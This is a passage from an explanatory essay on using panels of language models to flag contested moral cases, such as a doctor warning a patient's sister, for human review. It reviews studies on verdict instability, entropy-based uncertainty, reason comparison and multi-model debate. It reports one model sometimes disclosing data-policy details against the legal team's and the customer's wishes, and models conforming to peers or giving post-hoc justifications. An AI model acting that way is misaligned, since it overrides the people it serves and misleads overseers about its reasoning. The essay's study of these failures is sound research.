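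The ranking reversed when the aim was to avoid costly decisions. In the main example, leaving up a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a human review costs 0.5. Yadav treats the share of people who call a comment toxic as the chance that it is toxic, which gives these expected costs:

| People who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
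|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | nothing |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | nothing |

When 50% of people consider a comment harmful, disagreement is at its highest, but a review has no benefit because removing the comment is no worse than asking someone. A review has the most benefit at about 17%, where most people agree that the comment is harmless but a mistake in either direction would be serious. By this measure, escalating comments based on the six narrow questions was hardly better than choosing them at random, while escalating based on the model's confidence was clearly better.

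The model's confidence worked best largely by accident, because the model greatly overestimated toxicity. When it returned 50%, only about 24% of people on average had called the comment toxic. Its least confident answers therefore fell near the 17% point, where review reduces the expected cost most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities to match human ratings, escalating the answers closest to 50% was slightly worse than escalating at random. Yadav advises anyone with well-calibrated probabilities to calculate the expected cost directly. When a missed toxic comment counted as only twice as bad as a wrong removal, the narrow questions worked better than the model's confidence.

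A hospital could have the same two aims. It might want people to decide the sister's case because it is contested. It might also want people to review a case on which nearly everyone agrees, if a rare mistake would expose a patient to violence at home. A split among models might help identify contested cases, but finding the second kind requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the hospital used a single "uncertainty" score for both aims, it could send the committee the wrong cases for each.

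It is unclear how far the toxicity results extend. The narrow questions worked because they matched what people disagreed about. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets scored only 0.52, and the original six questions did no better on a separate set of hate-speech comments. The confidence of Perspective, a specialist toxicity model trained on the same kind of comments, already tracked human disagreement fairly well. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), human agreement on a hate-speech dataset was highest where each model's probabilities were most concentrated, though the pattern was less consistent at intermediate levels. Confidence can therefore be informative about human disagreement for some models and tasks.

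Yadav read both signals from single models. The study compared the accuracy and calibration of 14 leading models on just 56 comments, but it did not test whether the models disagreed with one another on the comments that divided people. Judging toxicity is also a narrower task than judging most moral dilemmas. Someone adapting the method to the sister's case would need to know beforehand that people differ over consent, the risk to the sister, trust in doctors and the family's claim to know, and would need to ask about each separately.

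### A test that would settle the question

To find out how often a panel of models misses a contested question by agreeing on it, researchers would have to give the same moral dilemmas to current models and to a large, varied group of people. They should draw the dilemmas at random from those an institution, such as a hospital, faces. Dilemmas chosen because models or philosophers disagree about them could show that model and human disagreement overlap, but not how often the institution should expect a miss.

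The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as contested, for instance at least 30% of people taking the minority view, and have enough people judge each dilemma to measure this. People and models need the same facts and options, including "it depends". Asking each model several times would show how many of the splits between models are due only to chance.

Misses and false alarms need separate figures, because one overall score can hide a rise in one and a fall in the other. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's uncertainty across a set of questions, which could supplement these figures. A high correlation means that the model is generally more uncertain about the questions that divide people more, even if it understates how much they disagree. The measure would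 also work for a panel of models, using the spread of their verdicts instead of one model's uncertainty.

Even an ideal panel would produce some misses and false alarms. Suppose each of five models answered like a person chosen at random. On questions that divide people 70–30, all five would agree 17% of the time, and the panel would miss the division. On questions where 90% of people agree, at least one model would dissent 41% of the time, raising a false alarm. The researchers should judge a real panel against these figures. The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on how much dissent triggers a review, so they would have to report results for several thresholds, such as one dissent or two.

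The choice of whom to survey may matter most. Suppose 90% of doctors favor silence in the sister's case and 90% of people with a genetic disease in the family favor a warning. In a survey of doctors alone, there would be broad agreement, so five votes for silence would count as a success. The same five votes would count as a miss if the survey included both groups in equal numbers, because opinion would then be evenly divided.

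## How to tell a conflict of values from an error or an unstable answer

An ethics committee that meets twice a month should spend its time on cases where the models have the facts right but rank the patient's privacy and the sister's health differently. It shouldn't spend an hour on a split that would disappear if someone asked the models again, or on one caused by a model overlooking the patient's refusal. All three kinds of disagreement can produce the same 3–2 vote, so the hospital needs a way to tell them apart.

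### How easily verdicts flip

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how often a model changes its verdict when the underlying conflict stays the same. The researchers took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a language model write about 30,000 altered versions. Four models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also ask for more information. On a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

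| What changed | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | An added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | A claim that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The story retold in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Instructions in a separate message from the developer | 22.5% |
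| Form of the question | No list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

When the researchers repeated a question in the same words, the models contradicted themselves 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. Trivial edits therefore changed the verdict no more often than repetition alone, but a new point of view changed it much more often. The 55% figure is the least certain, because another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and about a fifth of that advice contained none.

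Any two of the models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the dilemmas, with an average of 71%. Two models therefore disagreed 29% of the time on average, while a single model disagreed with its own earlier verdict 24% of the time when only the point of view changed. A hospital that sees two models disagree once can't assume there is a lasting difference between them.

Some changes in a model's verdict are easier to justify than others. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. A person might also think worse of someone who shows no doubt. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists other features that affect people's verdicts, including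 how emotional a case is and how close the people in it are. Retelling a case in the third person can change that sense of closeness. Moving the instructions from one message to another gives a model no comparable reason to change its verdict.

Models that reason before answering were not much steadier. Four of them still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts in the part of the study that varied the instructions. However, rechecking in their written reasoning was a useful sign of disagreement. These models tended to recheck their conclusions on the same dilemmas, and models agreed with one another on only 25% of the dilemmas that prompted the most rechecking, compared with 82% of those that prompted the least.

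### Why textbook dilemmas give steadier answers

In Madur's study, rewording changed at most one in ten of any model's verdicts. Part of the difference from the Reddit study comes from how changes were counted. The Reddit study allowed five verdicts, so a switch from blaming the other party to blaming no one counted as a change, even though neither verdict blamed the narrator. Only 58% of the changes on altered stories affected whether the narrator was to blame, and these made up about 7% of all verdicts.

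The dilemmas also differ. Madur suspects that models have memorized the classic cases, and if so, they can repeat the remembered answer however someone words the question. A textbook dilemma also states the morally relevant facts and leaves out nearly everything else, whereas a model reading a Reddit post has to pick those facts out of a long story told by someone with an interest in the verdict.

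The difference is even greater when the dilemma arises during a job. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents in three scripted jobs. In one, a monitoring system detects a chemical leak and has to decide whether to act before the lawyers finish their review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a bank's assistant can answer a question about data policy or just send a link. Each job had five levels of seriousness, with five wordings per level, and each model faced every version 100 times.

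For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Madur had tested the same model on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas, and with reasoning off it gave the same verdict both times on all ten. A model can therefore be steady on textbook dilemmas and unsteady on other tasks, though the 99 points are a worst case and several models were almost perfectly steady in the chemical job.

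*Discerning What Matters* (2025) examined whether models' apparent competence depends on moral stories that pick out the relevant features in advance. According to Libert and colleagues' summary, it found that models have trouble picking out the relevant features from irrelevant detail. A busy doctor typing up the sister's case would include the family history, the test results and perhaps a quarrel between the sisters. These notes would look more like a Reddit post than a textbook dilemma, so a hospital should test its panel on real case notes.

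### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

If each model answers the same question many times, a standard formula can separate a model's wavering from lasting differences between models. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question that a model answers "yes" with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it is equally likely to give either. The formula then says

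total uncertainty = average uncertainty within models + disagreement between models

The total is the entropy of all the models' answers pooled together. Suppose two models answer many times whether the doctor may warn the sister:

| Model A says yes | Model B says yes | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

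Half of the pooled answers are "yes" in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. When both models answer at random, all of it comes from variation within each model. When one always says yes and the other always says no, all of it comes from the difference between them. When one says yes 90% of the time and the other 10%, each model has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the difference between them.

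One answer from each model isn't enough to calculate these figures. Two models that answer yes or no at random will disagree half the time, and if each is asked only once, that will look the same as a firm disagreement. Repeating the question in the same words isn't enough either. A model could answer yes every time to "may the doctor warn the sister?" and no every time to "may the doctor break the patient's confidence?" The entropy of its answers would be 0 for each question but 1 bit for the two pooled. In tests by Libert and colleagues, several models had a spread across wordings about ten times the statistical error within one wording.

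Even with perfect data, the formula can't distinguish a conflict of values from a mistake. Suppose A always says yes and B always says no. B may have missed that the disease is treatable, or B may have read everything correctly and put confidentiality first. The percentages are 100 and 0 either way, so the formula gives 0 bits within systems and 1 bit between them. Any other calculation that uses only the verdicts has the same limitation.

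Engineers usually call the between-model part "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. The term fits B's mistake well but B's ranking of values poorly. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) make this objection in *Knowing When to Escalate* and try to solve the problem by also looking at the models' reasons.

### Comparing reasons as well as votes

Wawer and Chudziak built a panel of personas for content moderation. They prompted one small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to judge each comment five times, once each with a focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each persona explained its reasoning and decided whether to keep or remove the comment.

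A second program converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers averaged the similarity over all ten pairs of explanations and called the reasons similar if the average was at least 0.72, a cutoff they chose on a separate set of 200 comments. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five personas gave the same one. This produces four states, which they interpret as follows:

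- **Same verdict, similar reasons:** the case is probably safe to automate.
- **Same verdict, different reasons:** several lines of thought support the verdict.
- **Split verdict, different reasons:** the personas may have understood the comment differently, or may lack context.
- **Split verdict, similar reasons:** the personas see the same considerations but weigh them differently, which may indicate a conflict of values.

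The test used 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that keeps each human rater's score. The figures below show how much people disagreed about the comments in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Different reasons | Similar reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | 0.34 (197 comments) | 0.59 (41 comments) |
| Split 3–2 | 0.73 (635 comments) | 0.81 (127 comments) |

People disagreed most about comments in the state that Wawer and Chudziak associate with value conflict. Wawer and Chudziak also measured how well their method picked out the quarter of comments people disagreed about most. It scored an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with 0.66 for a measure based only on the votes and 0.61 for a single model's stated confidence. A classifier trained on human ratings did about as well, at 0.73.

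The advantage remained when the researchers replaced the model with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3. It disappeared when all five personas received the same prompt, so it depends on giving the personas different priorities. The researchers didn't test a panel of different models like the hospital's.

The method could save a committee a lot of reading. The personas split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so escalating every split would leave the committee with about three quarters of the comments to read. The personas gave similar reasons in only 127 of those splits. However, most of the information about human disagreement came from the votes. By the figures in the table, average human disagreement was about 0.38 where the personas agreed and 0.74 where they split. Among the splits, it was only slightly higher where the reasons were similar (0.81) than where they were not (0.73).

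The top row of the table fits their interpretation less well. People disagreed far more about comments on which the personas agreed for similar reasons than about comments on which they agreed for different reasons. If similar reasons and a shared verdict made a case safe to automate, people should have agreed about the comments in the top row too. There were only 41 of these, so the result could be due to chance. Or the personas may tend to give similar explanations for a certain kind of comment, such as a vague political complaint, that divides people whatever the personas decide.

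### What similar wording can hide

One explanation in the sister's case might read, "The patient agreed to disclosure, so the doctor may tell the sister." Another might read, "The patient did not agree to disclosure, so the doctor may not tell the sister." The verdicts are opposite because the models disagree about a fact in the case notes. A program that compares the texts could easily mislabel this as a conflict of values, since the wording is nearly identical.

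Two texts can also make the same moral point and get a low similarity score. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared lists of moral considerations written by philosophers and by models. They warn that this kind of similarity score responds to wording and sentence structure, not to moral content, so they also had a language model read the candidate pairs. Of the 5,181 pairs that the model judged to make the same point or a closely related one, a third had a similarity below 0.70, the researchers' own cutoff for a match in another part of the study. They used a different program to calculate similarity, so the cutoffs in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

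Explanations can also resemble one another because models tend to explain different cases in the same style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which range from fear of punishment to abstract principle. Every model's scores were almost uniform across six dilemmas, with a consistency above 0.90, while figures for people are typically well below 0.60. If a model explains every case in the same way, we can learn little about the sister's case from similar explanations of it.

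Wawer and Chudziak call a split in verdicts with similar reasons "the signature of irreducible value pluralism" in their theory, but they are more cautious about causes in their limitations. They discuss a comment complaining that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The harm and community personas wanted to remove it, and the free-expression and legal personas wanted to keep it. The split could come from a conflict between safety and free speech, or equally from missing context, since nobody knows who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak accept that they can't tell with their method which explanation is right, and that human raters may also disagree because a comment is unclear or a rater was careless.

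### The same pattern on questions with answers

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) studied the structure of disagreement on 2,750 factual questions and seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Five personas of one model answered each question. When they split, the model read all five explanations and scored the disagreement on features such as how much evidence the two sides shared, whether the minority raised something new, and how late in their reasoning the two sides diverged. A simple statistical formula then used these scores to estimate the chance that the majority was right.

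This method worked somewhat better than counting votes, with an average AUROC of 0.80 against 0.77, and its probabilities were much closer to the actual rates of correct answers. It also worked on question types it hadn't trained on. The majority was less reliable when the minority made a strong argument with new evidence. Jiang found that the majority was usually right when both sides used the same evidence and disagreed only at the end.

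Wawer and Chudziak would send that last kind of split to a person, while Jiang treats it as reassuring. Both can be right, because they are predicting different things. Someone who has the same evidence as everyone else but reaches a different answer to a factual question has probably made a mistake at the last step. On a moral question, the last step may be where people weigh one value against another, so a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake. To know which interpretation applies to the sister's case, the committee would first have to know whether the dispute is about facts or values, which is what it wanted to learn from the pattern.

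The reassurance is also limited. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the majority was right 60% of the time when the two sides shared their evidence and diverged late in their reasoning. With a 40% chance of error, those cases would still need human review under the hospital's earlier rule, which calls for a review once that chance passes 10%. When the two sides shared little evidence, the majority was right 25% of the time, but that figure comes from only eight questions.

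Jiang's result about new evidence is more useful to the hospital. If only one model's answer includes a claim that the patient refused, someone can check it against the case notes. A panel that included a second, weaker model split less often than one built from a single model, but its splits were more informative, at least on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### The same verdict for different reasons

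Comparing reasons is worthwhile even when all the models on a panel agree. The models that Machidon and colleagues tested usually gave the same verdicts as people but often cited different principles. The principles people cited overlapped only a little more with other people's than with the models' (0.42 against 0.35 in everyday cases), so much of the difference between models and people reflects the ordinary variety of human reasons.

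How people and models differ is more informative than how much they differ. In cases about duties and excuses, people most often rejected an excuse as irrelevant to the duty, while models most often called it morally wrong. The principle people cited most often in these cases was promise-keeping. Models cited it much less often, and cited harm, respect and justice more.

Suppose a nurse and a model both answer that a doctor must not warn a patient's sister. The nurse's reason is that the doctor promised confidentiality when the patient took the test, and the model's is that disclosure would be disrespectful. If the consent form turns out to say that the clinic might inform relatives at risk, the nurse's answer may change and the model's may not, so their agreement may hold only for the case as first described.

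This assumes that the stated reasons helped produce the verdicts, which isn't certain. In the Reddit study, the tone and vocabulary of explanations changed with the instructions, and the researchers regard the explanations as justifications for a verdict the model has already reached. Madur compared the ethical theory each model named with the vocabulary of its reasoning. The two matched about 90% of the time for three models but only 24% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 24% figure is weak evidence because only 25 of Claude's reasoning texts contained any of the words Madur was looking for.

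A hospital can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a model recommends silence because publicity would discourage genetic testing, the hospital can add that nobody outside the family will ever hear of the disclosure. If the model still recommends silence but gives a different reason, the first reason probably wasn't decisive.

### Five checks on the sister's case

These findings suggest a series of checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. Nobody seems to have tested the whole series, and some of the checks have better evidence behind them than others.

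| Check | What it can expose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Chance | Tested on moral questions |
| Reword | Dependence on wording | Tested on moral questions |
| Fix the facts | Misreadings and different assumptions | Partly tested |
| Compare the reasons | A consideration that one side missed | Partly tested, with conflicting readings |
| Swap the rankings of values | A conflict of values | Inference |

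Suppose models A, B and C say that the doctor may warn the sister, and D and E say that the doctor may not.

The hospital asks each model the question ten times. Three times would be too few, because a model that answers at random gives three matching answers 25% of the time, but ten matching answers only 0.2% of the time. If C says yes in only six of its ten answers, it has no settled verdict, and the vote becomes 2–2. The question may still be hard, because a model may waver when the two values are finely balanced. In the Reddit study, a model's verdicts were roughly twice as likely to flip when the story changed if the model had wavered on the original dilemma, and the researchers think that many of these dilemmas were truly ambiguous.

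Next, the hospital rewords the question, describing the act as warning the sister, as breaking a confidence, and in the third person. A person should check that each version keeps the case the same, as two reviewers did for a sample of the Reddit alterations. If E switches sides whenever the question mentions the sister first, its vote for silence depends more on the wording than on the case. This check is most important when one model disagrees with all the others. When the Reddit researchers altered the stories, agreement between models rose slightly, apparently because some outliers joined the majority.

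A and B now favor a warning, and D favors silence. The hospital can ask each system factual questions, such as whether the patient consented, to catch a misreading. It can then give all three the same facts: early treatment works, the patient has refused twice, and the law permits disclosure but doesn't require it.

People can still disagree about which action is better after seeing the consequences of each. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the three raters were shown these consequences and agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but they agreed much less on which action was better overall (kappa 0.32).

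A split between models may also survive because one of them ignores the new facts. Libert and colleagues added facts and permissions that settled their dilemmas, so that everyone involved wanted the same option. In the bank job, GPT-5.4 took that option essentially every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it in about 72% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It sometimes still chose to give the customer details of the data policy after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. If D still favors silence, it may rank values differently, or it may be ignoring the new facts. The hospital can check by adding a version in which the patient agrees to disclosure and the sister asks for the result. If D favors silence even then, the split comes from a fault in D rather than a conflict of values.

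The hospital should compare the models' reasons, but a short explanation is a poor record of the considerations a model can recognize. Zhu and Lazar found that three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' considerations when asked to write a list, but only 68% to 72% when they analyzed the case. The hospital should therefore ask A, B and D for full lists, then ask which items decided their answers. If the risk to the sister's children appears only on A's list, the hospital should show it to B and D and ask again. If the lists match but the deciding items differ, a conflict of values becomes more likely.

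The models might also be using the same word in different senses. Machidon and colleagues describe a seller who thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the human raters found this reasonable, but the leading models did not, apparently because they interpreted "deserve" as requiring a more formal claim. A and D could similarly disagree over what counts as "serious harm", and defining the term might resolve their disagreement.

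Finally, the hospital swaps the models' rankings. It tells A to give a patient's confidentiality more weight than a relative's health, and tells D to do the reverse. If A then favors silence and D favors a warning, their different rankings are enough to explain their original disagreement. If D still favors silence, either it is not following the instruction or the two models differ about something else, such as whether a warning would do any good.

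A successful swap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an instruction to put confidentiality first nearly tells A what to answer. A would probably obey it even if its original disagreement with D came from a mistake. It would help to use the ranking each model showed in other cases instead. For example, D might have said that a lawyer should keep a client's secret even when a third party will lose money. The hospital could show A several of D's decisions like this one, without any instruction about the sister, and see whether A's verdict changes. The nearest existing evidence is Wawer and Chudziak's finding that their method lost its advantage when all the personas had the same priorities. But they created the splits in their study with prompts, and splits between different developers' models may have other causes.

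Even if a split remains after all five checks, one of the rankings may be wrong. But the committee would at least know it was choosing between rankings rather than correcting a misreading.

Researchers could test this series of checks by creating disagreements whose causes they know. They could delete the refusal from one model's copy of the case, tell another model to put confidentiality first, and let a third model's answer vary between runs. Someone who doesn't know which model was given which treatment would then run the checks and try to identify the cause of each disagreement.

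## What discussion does to moral judgement in groups of people and of models

When five models split 3–2 on whether the doctor may warn the patient's sister, the hospital could have them discuss the case. The two in the minority may have overlooked that the disease is treatable, and a short discussion could correct that. But if all five then agree, the hospital needs to know whether the two changed their answers because of new information or only because they were outnumbered. An ethics committee has the same problem whenever its members discuss a case before anyone has written down a view.

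### Groups of people give more weight to results

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared people's own answers to moral dilemmas with the answers groups agreed on after talking. They ran one experiment face to face and another online, according to Keshmirian's thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), where the work first appeared.

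Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reprints the main findings of a study in which groups were more utilitarian than individuals, meaning readier to accept a harmful act that does more good overall. The discussion didn't change the members' own judgements, so people had consented to a group verdict that they didn't necessarily believe. A committee that records a unanimous decision may therefore be as divided as it was before the meeting, and only a private vote afterwards would show it.

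The groups also felt less stress than individuals after answering, so one explanation is that being in a group makes it easier to approve of something unpleasant. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025) tested three other explanations: that groups care more about consequences, care less about moral norms, or are less reluctant to act. It used several versions of a dilemma, which differed in whether acting brought the better result and whether a moral norm was for or against acting. People guided by consequences change their answer when the results change, people guided by norms change it when the norm changes, and people who dislike acting hold back in every version. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act.

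If that is right, a committee may favor warning the sister more readily than its members would alone because discussion draws attention to her health, not because anyone values confidentiality less. But discussion doesn't always push people toward the greatest total benefit. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda in which people divided limited resources in ways that favored the worst-off after talking with each other.

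### Who brings a group to agreement

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied when people who disagree about a moral issue reach agreement. In two large experiments, participants gave their own opinions and then met in groups of three to look for a shared answer. In *How can groups make good decisions*, a talk about the research, Sigman and Ariely describe giving people two minutes to do this. Many groups agreed even though their members had started with opposite views.

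People with extreme opinions are usually confident, and people near the middle are often unsure. Many of the groups that reached agreement instead had extreme members who were not very confident and one member who was highly confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call these moderates "confident grays". They had the most influence on the group's answer, apparently because they mediated. The researchers observed this pattern in the groups that happened to form, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned a confident gray to only some groups.

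So a middling answer can mean either that the respondent is unsure or that they are confident both sides have a point. If a panel of models returns only scores, the hospital can't tell which is meant unless it also asks each model how confident it is.

Agreement in a small group is also weak evidence that a question was easy. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs who talked face to face agreed about moral issues more often than other people expected when they imagined the same conversations.

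An ethics committee is also a small group, so its decision on the sister's case may depend on who attends. The hospital could measure this by giving the same case notes to two committees that don't confer. If 70% of the committees that might hear a certain kind of case would allow the warning, two of them will reach different decisions 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A panel of models that disagreed with one committee on 42% of such cases would agree with it as often as a second committee would. Without this comparison, a hospital could mistake ordinary variation between committees for errors by the models.

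### Copies of one model shift as well

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues looked for the same utilitarian shift in six language models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgement. Each copy finished with a private reflection.

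The groups gave higher ratings than models did alone when the action meant harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five. Across all six models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. Every model showed this shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, such as from flipping a switch, the ratings did not change significantly.

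Each group consisted of copies of one model considering the same dilemma, so no member had facts or experience that the others lacked. Such differences are the usual reason for expecting a group to do better. The study also compared one solo reflection with six rounds of discussion, so some of the shift may come from extra thinking rather than from the discussion itself.

Models seem to shift for different reasons than people do. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral norm when doing so brought the better result. Llama 3.3 groups became more favorable even to some actions with the worst results, which concern for consequences cannot explain. In the figures reported by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, the estimated change was positive for five of the six models on questions about harming someone for a greater good, but negative for five of the six on questions about impartiality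 between strangers and people close to them. The impartiality figures make doubtful their suggestion that some models became more impartial.

If the two accounts are right, a human committee that changes its judgement after discussion has probably thought more about consequences, while a group of models may only have become more permissive. The hospital shouldn't treat a shift among models as if it were a shift in a human committee.

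### Which model gives way

The hospital's panel uses different models, and some may change their verdicts more readily than others. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected 3,272 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and kept the 1,000 that most divided the commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then spent up to four rounds debating who was at fault, choosing among five verdicts. The researchers instructed the models to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change sides merely to agree.

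In one version, both models answered at the same time and saw each other's answer only before the next round. The table shows GPT-4.1's debates with the other two, in numbers of dilemmas out of 1,000:

| GPT-4.1's opponent | Disagreed at first | Agreed after debate | Opponent changed its verdict | GPT-4.1 changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 339 | 245 | 282 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 464 | 290 | 412 | 6 |

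When GPT-4.1 debated another model, most of the disagreements disappeared, nearly always because the other model changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator of blame in about 80% of its first answers, far more often than the others did. A hospital that read only the final verdicts would therefore see GPT-4.1's leniency presented as the other models' judgement. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, each changed its verdict on about a third of the dilemmas.

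In the other version, the models took turns, so the second speaker saw the first one's verdict before answering. The order greatly affected how often they disagreed. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer (66%).

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own earlier verdict, from conformity, the tendency to adopt verdicts that others have already given. Having already chosen a verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it again by 8.3, compared with 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Each other model that had already given a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, almost no effect,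 for Claude. Whether GPT-4.1 appears to keep its own verdict or follow others therefore depends on whether it answers first or second.

When all three models took turns in a debate, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma. This is the most worrying result for escalation, because these were the dilemmas that had most divided people. A hospital that referred only the disputes remaining after debate would have sent its committee almost none of them.

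Some of the agreement might be real persuasion. In simultaneous debates that ended in agreement, the overlap between the values the two models cited grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in those that didn't. But a model that adopts another's verdict may also copy its vocabulary, which would increase the overlap even without real persuasion. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the three models are now old. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested separately, changed its verdicts as rarely as GPT-4.1 did but did not tend to follow earlier speakers, so the order effects probably vary a lot between models.

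### Peer pressure and wording

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) had groups of six models discuss 90 statements from the Greatest Good Benchmark, the questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the researchers shuffled the order each time. Groups tended to move toward the ends of the 1–7 scale. The average of the models' separate answers predicted a group's conclusion poorly.

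Each model gave a one-sentence reason with its rating, and an AI judge sorted the reasons into types. The judge labeled peer pressure as the reason for converging in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.2% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These figures are based on what the models wrote, so a model that followed the group without mentioning it would count as independent.

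The researchers also reversed the questions. One original statement was that it is morally correct to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The reversed version was that it is morally correct to let the millions go on suffering instead. They reversed the answer scale as well, so that a consistent model would give about the same number both times. Most models' scores on questions about harm shifted a lot, sometimes crossing neutral, and they shifted in the groups too. The two statements aren't exact opposites, since someone could think both courses are permissible, but that probably doesn't account for changes this large. Discussion didn't remove the models' sensitivity to wording. If the phrase "break the patient's confidence" affects the answers of all five models on the hospital's panel, even a long discussion among them may not reveal it.

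### When the lone dissenter was closest to people

Private votes taken before a debate make it possible to see what disagreement the debate removed. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models vote privately on 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should save. When the votes were not unanimous, the models read one another's reasons and debated in random order for up to five rounds.

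The models were unanimous on 364 dilemmas before the debate and 947 after it, so debate removed 92% of the 636 initial disagreements. The odds of switching were about 27 times as high for a model that began in the minority as for one that began in the majority.

Todorov and colleagues then compared the models' preferences with those of the millions of people who took the survey. They measured how much each of nine features, such as a person's age or whether the victim was an animal, affected the choice of whom to spare. The average gap between models and people rose from 0.209 in the private votes to 0.315 after debate. The gap grew most on the choice between humans and animals, where the models settled on always saving the humans. It shrank somewhat for age and almost vanished for gender.

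Part of this increase would happen without any debate. Suppose people choose to save the humans 80% of the time and the models vote 4–1 for the humans in every dilemma. The models' pooled votes are then also 80% for the humans. If the dissenter gives way during debate, the models save the humans 100% of the time, 20 points more often than people do. A majority vote would produce the same result. The study compares decisions after debate with pooled private votes, not with a majority vote, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from debate.

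The change in Qwen3 is harder to dismiss. Its private votes were the closest to people's, with a gap of 0.111, but after debate the gap was 0.320. Qwen3 also began in the minority more often than any other model, and it switched the most often. Being closer to the public doesn't make a model right, as Todorov and colleagues acknowledge. But a hospital that wants to find the questions that divide people would want answers from the model that most resembles them, and debate made that model's answers much less like people's.

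The 53 disagreements that survived don't seem to have been concentrated in the subjects on which people were most divided. They were most common in dilemmas about age (14 of 167) and least common in those about humans and animals (4 of 175), but saving the young and saving humans were both among the three strongest preferences that people showed in the survey. These counts are too small to settle whether surviving disagreements are especially informative.

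### Facts that drop out along the way

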